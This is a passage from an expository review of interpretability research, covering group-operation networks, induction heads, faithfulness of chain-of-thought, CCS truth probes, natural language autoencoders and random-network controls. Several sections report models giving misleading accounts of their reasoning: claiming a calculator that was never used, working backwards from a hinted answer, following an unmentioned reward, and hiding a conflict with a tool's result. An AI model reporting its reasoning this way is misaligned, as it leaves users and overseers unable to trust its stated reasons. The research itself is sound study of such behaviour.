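A network that tracks cards this way would pass most of the tests for matrix multiplication. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are weights on the first row of the permutation matrix of *a*, since that row shows where the first card goes. They sum to zero, so the neuron's input lies entirely within the standard representation. The measured share of the weights explained by that representation would therefore be 100 per cent.

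The matrix ρ(*ab*) would also seem to be present. Across all pairs *a* and *b* with the same product, the neuron's output is always 0 if that product sends the first card to fifth place, and averages 2 otherwise. The average is therefore exactly 2 minus twice the entry in row 1, column 5 of the product's permutation matrix. Projecting the neuron's activity onto functions of the product, as Chughtai and colleagues did, will recover that entry even though the network has not multiplied any matrices. Deleting the same component destroys the information about the card, so the deletion experiments would also succeed.

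The scores correlate with characters for a similar reason. The trace in the third step depends on how many cards *ab* and *c* put in the same position. This number equals the number of cosets of the form "card *i* goes to position *j*" that contain both *ab* and *c*. With four cards, the 24 candidates divide as follows.

| Cards in the same position in *ab* and *c* | Number of candidates | Shared cosets | Standard character |
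|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | −1 |

Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection. They also disputed some of the evidence. They looked for stored matrices and matrix multiplication in their own networks and found neither, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

Both accounts predict that the four tests will succeed in every network trained on S₅, so further successes, even across fifty seeds or seven groups, could not have favored one account over the other.

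### The tests meant to separate them

Stander and colleagues therefore made changes to the networks for which the coset account gave definite predictions. Reversing the sign of both inputs to every neuron should do little harm, because sums of zero stay zero, but reversing only one should do severe harm. The test they considered most distinctive was replacing the ReLU with the absolute value. A single neuron would then output zero only when its sum is zero, so it would no longer need a partner. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they described as a strange property that the matrix account does not predict.

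Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53 in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the networks could not be using the coset algorithm.

| Change | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | 53-hour clock: accuracy | 53-hour clock: loss |
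|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the weights for *a* and *b* | 1% | 4.8 | 4% | 4.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign for *a* only | 0% | 22 | 0% | 17 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Wu and colleagues explain the fall in loss by writing ReLU(*x*) as (*x* + |*x*|)/2. In the S₅ networks, the *x*/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so only |*x*|/2 remains. Replacing ReLU(*x*) with |*x*| therefore roughly doubles the gap between the right answer's score and the others, which makes an accurate network more confident. A rough calculation supports this. If every wrong answer scored the same amount below the right one, doubling that gap would reduce a loss of 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a somewhat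 larger drop than the one measured.

The result does not contradict the matrix account, which makes no prediction about this test because it does not specify how the ReLUs multiply matrices. The test had looked decisive because only the coset account predicted the result, but the clock networks show that at least one other algorithm gives the same outcome. This control may be weaker than it seems, however, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports approximate cosets in networks trained on this kind of addition.

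Other observations distinguish the accounts better. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights of neurons tracking the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons that merely tracked related subgroups, which often share a representation. This favours the coset account, because the network combines neurons by coset rather than by representation.

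But the coset account is also incomplete. A function that is constant on cosets can mix several representations, and for most subgroups of S₅ it usually would, yet each neuron uses only one. Stander and colleagues could not explain why. Conversely, a function built from a single representation need not be constant on any cosets. The standard character of S₅, for example, takes its highest value only at the "do nothing" permutation, so it is not constant on any cosets. Each account describes a regularity that the other does not explain, and both regularities recurred in every network that Wu and colleagues examined.

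### The structure both had missed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and looked at how the neurons fit together. In the standard representation, the five card positions correspond to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, just as four card positions correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron uses a pair of these points. In about half the networks, every pair had a neuron, and all the neurons in a circuit measured the points along the same direction.

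In terms of cards, this means that all 25 types of neuron share one list of values for the positions, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If *v* is that list, and we leave out constants that do not affect the ranking, the score becomes

$$
\text{score}(c) = -\sum_{\text{cards}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v(p) - v(q)\big)
$$

Here *a* moves a card to position *p*, and *b* would move it from position *q* to its place in *c*. For the right answer, *p* and *q* are the same for every card, so the score is zero. For a wrong answer, the *q*s are the *p*s in a different order. Their values have the same total, so at least one card has a *p* with a higher value than its *q*, which makes the score negative.

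Take the two swaps that turn ABC into BCA, with the values 2, 0 and −2 for the three positions.

| Candidate | Cards placed as in BCA | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | 3 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | −2 |
| BAC | 1 | −2 |
| CBA | 1 | −4 |
| ABC | 0 | −4 |
| CAB | 0 | −4 |

The scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the standard character, even though the calculation never takes a trace. They differ from the character on CBA, which has one card in the right place but scores no better than the candidates with none.

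Any other pair of permutations would give the same six scores, attached to different candidates, so the right answer always leads by 2. The matrix account also implies a constant lead, since every pair gives the same set of traces. The coset account does not, because it specifies which sums must be zero but not how large the others should be. A network with badly chosen values could have many sums so close to zero that it would make mistakes.

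The new account also explains a puzzle in the 2023 results. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn them about equally often, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard one needs 5 points, so a complete set of pairs takes 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and therefore 100 neurons. The networks never learned the six-dimensional representation, which needs 20 points and therefore 400 neurons, because they had only 128.

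### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
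4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

If the correct answer leads by 2 in the idealised network and that lead can shrink by at most 1.5 in the real network, the real network's answer is certainly right. If the lead could shrink by as much as 2.5, the program cannot guarantee that the answer is right, though it may be.

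We could also find the accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs, so the proof is informative only if the explanation saves work. It saves work in the second step, where the program needs to run the idealised network only once because the lead is the same for every pair. The whole proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and the advantage grows with the size of the group.

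A false explanation cannot produce a high bound, because it would lead to an idealised network that either gets answers wrong or differs too much from the real one. Wu and colleagues could therefore safely generate several descriptions of each network automatically and keep the one with the best result. With most other measures of faithfulness, choosing the best of several attempts would exaggerate the score.

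The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. A program based on the coset account gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network, because the real scores could always differ from the idealised ones by more than the correct answer's lead. Wu and colleagues did not build a program for the matrix account, which does not specify how the network does the multiplication step.

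Of the 100 networks, 45 lacked the full structure. In some, the neurons did not share a common direction, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The networks without a common direction tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. But all 100 networks had neurons that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so the earlier tests would have produced the same result for every network, even though the networks did not all work in the same way.

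A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one, because the program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in translating the coset account, which they still regard as a partial explanation. Their own account also did less well on some other groups, such as the even permutations of five cards, where 78 per cent of the networks lacked the full structure. The method also requires a precise definition of the right answer for every input, which is available for multiplying permutations but not for most of what language models do.

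### What remains of the matrix account

Chughtai and colleagues' central observation, that each neuron works with a single irreducible representation, has held up well. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training leads to this result from almost every random starting point, for any finite group. The proof concerns networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLUs, and it simplifies the loss by assuming that the scores are still small.

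The same theorem limits what a neuron can do with a representation. The neuron's weights have rank one, so it receives a single number calculated from ρ(*a*), such as the value of the first card's new position, rather than the whole matrix. Wu and colleagues had observed the same thing in their S₅ networks. Such a network can still be said to combine representations, and its scores do depend on *a*, *b* and *c* in the way the matrix account requires. But its neurons do not reach those scores by multiplying two matrices, as that account claims.

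Researchers still use the 2023 algorithm. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) starts from its three steps to study multiplication in transformers. Researchers also haven't fully settled why networks prefer some representations. He and colleagues found that their networks learned higher-dimensional representations more often, and they attribute this to the larger share of the random starting weights that those representations receive. The number of neurons needed may therefore matter less in networks like theirs.

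### Induction heads and learning from examples

A similar problem arose in language models. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that in models of many sizes, induction heads appear during training at about the same time as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the prompt. The researchers proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning.

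Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. The coincidence in timing alone could not show which kind of head causes in-context learning, so they disabled each kind while leaving the other intact. In 12 language models, the ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

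Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began training as induction heads. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex mechanism, which would explain why the timing agreed across models even if induction heads contribute little in the finished model. However, the two studies measured slightly different abilities. The 2022 work mainly measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than early ones, and induction heads may matter more for that than for learning a task from examples.

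## The same answer to every prompt: models' stated reasons and probes for belief

Language models can describe their own reasoning, but a model may give the same account every time because people usually write that account, even if it computed the answer another way. Researchers have also tried to bypass what models write by training probes to treat a statement and its negation consistently, but many properties unrelated to truth also meet that requirement.

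### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model actually used two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

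The first path combined "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The second worked like a table of memorised sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The researchers tested the table on another prompt, where the model had to complete a year and the entry for 6 and 9 was active. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

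Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, the model would probably give the same explanation however the question was worded, since most written explanations of addition describe carrying. The correct sum also fails to support that explanation, because carrying and the model's actual method both give 95.

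Sometimes the written steps matched the computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They could have missed one, because their tools capture only part of the computation.

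In another version of the cosine problem, the user said the final answer was 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square root problem, the model computed 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

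Turpin and colleagues had used a similar test in 2023 to study chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the design. Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the prompt that should not affect the answer. Sometimes the user suggested an answer, and sometimes the correct option in every worked example was (A). They also edited some questions to invite stereotypes. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the cue changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention the cue.

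For example, a model might correctly calculate 3! as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the user suggests that the answer is 3, it might write "3! = 3" and give no sign that the suggestion mattered. Asking again with the suggestion still in the prompt could produce the same reasoning every time. The researcher would see the influence only by removing the suggestion.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran this test on 11 open models. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Mistral 7B's reasoning passed in 1 of 100 examples, and its chat version's reasoning passed in 47. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that a 2025 study also found models acting on hints that their reasoning never mentioned.

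*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of omission in a much stronger model. When asked for a random odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave one until the researchers added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the paper notes that its behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

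In another case, they told the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Tracing its computation showed that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied mostly on its own result. A user would reasonably have assumed the number came from the tool.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

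Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests change the input and check whether the model's outputs fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree.

The tests also disagreed with one another. The table shows the share of examples that passed each of five tests on the sentence task, for LLaMA 2 7B and the older, much weaker GPT-2.

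| Change | The reasoning passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a biasing cue | The answer stays the same or the reasoning mentions the cue | 1% | 100% |
| Reword the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Insert a mistake | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |

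GPT-2 gave almost the same answer whatever the researchers changed, so it passed every test that required the answer to stay the same and failed every test that required it to change. The researchers could therefore learn nothing about its reasoning from its perfect score for stability.

Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP measure estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is about 0.46. On the three tasks in their main comparison, the models' average scores ranged from −0.21 to only 0.35.

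The paper that introduced CC-SHAP does not claim that it measures faithfulness either. CC-SHAP varied much less between runs than the other tests, because the contributions it compares stayed almost the same even when the model wrote a different explanation. Two explanations that give different reasons could therefore score about the same.

Researchers still use consistency tests. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation to support a different answer, then gives the model the edited explanation as context for the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A switch shows that an explanation in the prompt can change the model's answer, but not that the original explanation described how the model reached its original answer. The study's other measure labels the top-scoring quarter of explanations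 in each dataset as faithful, so about a quarter will pass regardless of quality.

Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is stronger against passing results than against failures. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation omits the hint, the explanation is missing a cause. They object that a model may not recognise the hint and so cannot be expected to mention it. Even if that is right, the explanation is still incomplete.

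Changing the input can also test claims about which parts of the input mattered, but it is much less useful for testing claims about internal steps. In the addition example, no choice of numbers would show whether the model carried digits or used the two parallel paths, as long as both methods gave the right sum.

### Looking for truth without asking the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without relying on its answers or on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

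1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe does not simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

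If the probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the loss for that question is

$$
\big[p^{+} - (1-p^{-})\big]^2 + \min\{p^{+},p^{-}\}^2
$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Training minimises the average loss over all questions. A probe for truth and a probe for falsehood can have the same loss, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

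Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. CCS also varied about half as much in accuracy between prompt wordings as the models' own answers did. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8 per cent.

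They argued that CCS works because truth is consistent under negation and few other features in a language model are likely to be.

### Why any yes-or-no property will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this condition perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. Define a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

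$$
\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0
$$

The first term is zero because the expression in brackets is *h* − *h*. The second is zero because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. CCS predicts the answer by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here gives *h*.

Suppose the property is whether a question mentions an animal.

| Question | Truth probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Animal probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ |
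|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Can pigs fly? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes are perfectly confident and consistent, and both have a loss of zero. The animal probe is wrong about pigs and Paris, but the loss does not reflect these errors because it is calculated without the correct answers. Adding more questions would not help, since the same construction works for any number of them.

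A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result, which covers any trained probe and any property. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the property, they replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1, so the first term of the loss stays at 0.01.

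The replacement would change the second term, because the original formula gives a lower loss for outputs near 0 but not for outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. This minimum is 0.1 both before and after the replacement, so the new probe has the same loss but predicts the chosen property.

These results show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only read information that lies along a direction in the activations. It could learn the animal probe only if some direction separated "animal, Yes" and "no animal, No" from the other two combinations. Experiments would have to test whether the model has such a direction.

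### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice by adding irrelevant information to film reviews and asking whether each review was positive. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. In each experiment, they trained the probe from 50 seeds without retraining the model.

The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance. Many seeds instead produced a probe that perfectly distinguished the two words, but others did not, so a researcher who compared seeds would have noticed that something was wrong.

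In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and stated her opinion of each review. Farquhar and colleagues had chosen these opinions at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Their results no longer split into two groups, so comparing seeds would not have revealed this error.

They caution that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion as such. Each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once in her opinion and once in the answer under test, so a probe could produce the same results by detecting whether the two words matched.

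In a third experiment, the prompt's worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt included no opinion about the new text to be classified. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give. These probes did well on other topics, so testing only on those topics would have missed the problem.

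Two other methods, *k*-means clustering and PCA, also tracked the added words and Alice's stated opinion, though neither requires probabilities to add up to 1. PCA, applied to the differences between paired activations, agreed with CCS more often than it would if their errors were independent. Two independent methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of questions. Agreement above that level suggests that the methods share errors as well as correct answers, perhaps because both favour the most prominent difference in the same activations.

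Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the distractions, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions without labels. CCS subtracts the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and in effect assumes that the next most prominent one is truth. Cluster-norm first sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the average difference between them, so the probe is more likely to find the intended answer.

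This helps with prominent distractions but does not separate what the model represents as true from what it represents as someone else's belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to remain for more sophisticated methods, because someone's beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules as the truth, and representing many people's beliefs helps a language model predict text. Burns had suggested that truth-like features might be few enough to list and examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model could represent the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

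### Text that stands for an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but its compressed version is a short English text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, writes a text *z* about an activation *h*. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation, AR(*z*). Training minimises

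$$
\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]
$$

which is the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The NLAs in the study recovered about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by training both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

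The texts do contain useful information. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA texts referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired translated questions with untranslated answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify properties of a document, such as the native language of an essay's author. The model did better with a few NLA texts about its own activations than with the document for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This agreement across wordings is better evidence than a model's repeated account of its own reasoning, because the researchers knew the right answers.

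But the texts also make many false claims about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore place more trust in claims that recur in the texts for neighbouring words. They found that recurring claims about the input were more likely to be true. They could not check this for claims about the model's thinking, which could also recur because the verbalizer tends to produce them.

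*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the initial summaries matter, using Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training soon removed that sentence. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space and cannot help the reconstructor tell activations apart.

False claims that varied with the input were much harder to remove. In another experiment, the initial summaries were deliberately false.

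| Initial summaries | Variance recovered | Claims true of the input after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The reconstructions were almost equally good, although one NLA's claims were true about ten times as often. This may be because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and text about the last word may be enough for most of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which described the end of the input, recovered 67 per cent of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the subject in ways the reconstructor could learn to decode. The experiments used one small model. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, despite recovering only 61 per cent of the variance.

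*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, from October 2026, argues that this weakness is built into the method. Its hypothetical example is a text stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

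*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each reconstruction with a single target activation, so the text doesn't have to rule out other explanations of that activation.

The best evidence against this criticism comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the texts. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, an NLA text suggested that the model planned to end it with "rabbit". They changed the text to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended in a way that fitted the edit. In the test with rewards for even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the texts made the model give odd numbers more often.

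These results show that the words identify something that affects the model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this but points out that the reward result does not show that the model had a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs could respond to the edit in the same way.

The same problem affects claims that a model knows it is being tested. NLA texts mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when researchers made the prompts more realistic. An activation that only registered artificial wording would produce the same pattern. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* therefore recommends reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a text separately, and labeling the explanatory part a hypothesis until an intervention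 has tested it.

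## Running the same analysis on a random network

Researchers can check whether an explanation would also turn up in a model that had learned nothing by running the whole analysis on a null model, such as a copy of the network with random weights. Rerunning the method, rewording a prompt or adding examples cannot show this. If the analysis finds the same kind of unit in the null model, finding that unit repeatedly in the trained model is not evidence that training produced it.

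Suppose that 80 of 100 latents for a trained model have labels that pass some test. If only 8 of 100 pass for a random copy, most of the 80 probably depend on something the model learned. If 76 pass, a good label is almost no evidence that a latent reflects learning. The same comparison is needed if the researcher retrains the SAE with ten new seeds and finds the same latents each time, because latents might recur just as often in SAEs for the random copy. A null model therefore helps to estimate how common shared-bias artifacts are, which the agreement among the ten SAEs in the earlier example could not show.

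*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures.

### What to randomise

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called its embedding. A stack of blocks then processes these vectors. Researchers can randomise the whole model or only part of it, depending on the question they want to answer.

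| Null model | What survives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Would any network of this design give the same result? |
| All weights random except the embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block reset | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
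| Activations shuffled between inputs | The activations, but not their link to the text | Does the method find patterns where there are none? |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Partly trained copy | What the model had learned by that point | When in training did the result appear? |
| Random SAE directions | The trained model and its activations | Does an SAE have to learn its directions to score well? |

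The choice of what to randomize has to fit the claim being tested. For example, randomly rotating the activations can't test a linear probe, because a probe rotated in the same way will be just as accurate. Using random SAE directions leaves the model fully trained, so it tests the SAE and its scores. Several of these controls take little compute even for large models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that resetting a block or rotating the activations takes at most one extra pass through the network.

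### A random BERT that detects sentiment

The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and doing so would probably remove these findings. It is harder to dismiss that a simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

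The probe can succeed because a random network still gives different words different vectors. Suppose "great" gets the vector (0.8, 0.3) and "awful" gets (−0.2, 0.9). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0.5 for "great" and −1.1 for "awful", so a probe can tell them apart. Now suppose a random layer turns each vector (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + 2*y*, *y*). The vectors become (1.4, 0.3) and (1.6, 0.9), but subtracting three times the second number from the first gives 0.5 and −1.1 again. The probe has learned from its training labels which words are positive, and the network has only kept the words distinct.

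To separate this from what the model has learned, the paper proposes a hypothesis test. The researcher trains the same probe on *B* random copies of the network and calculates

$$
\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network}}{B + 1}
$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The trained network passes the 5 per cent threshold only if at most four copies match it. Twenty copies are just enough to make a pass possible.

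On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the probes on 100 random copies. BERT's layers may still add something, since the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and a larger test might confirm it.

A second test used probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the token vectors and is still present after they pass through random layers.

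The third test concerned a claim that language models represent geography. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the last random block explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the trained blocks do add spatial information. But comparing the trained model only with guessing would have attributed to the blocks much of the information already present in the embeddings.

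### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model they compared the trained version with four others:

- a version in which random numbers replaced every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original weights
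- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the same word looked different every time

A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test on marked words. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance (0.5). Sixteen sample latents from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and four from the control's early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations roughly as well for the randomised versions as for the trained ones.

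The overlap was weaker in small models, where the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers, in which label scores separated trained networks from random ones.

The random networks and the trained model differed in how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured as an entropy. The entropy is near zero if the latent is active on a single token. It tended to stay low in the random networks but rose from layer to layer in the trained model. A typical latent in a random network responded to the word "small", and its label described adjectives of size. A latent in a late layer of the trained model responded to the beginnings of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie, and had a high entropy and a label score of 0.90.

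The control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The control's latents responded to a jumble of tokens that no label could describe. In the random networks, latents that responded to more varied tokens tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate labels.

### Does a match discredit the latent?

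There are two ways to understand the similar scores, and both may be partly right. The first is that the latents describe the data. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions *d*ᵢ with strengths *z*ᵢ, as the theory behind SAEs assumes. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the output is

$$
W \sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)
$$

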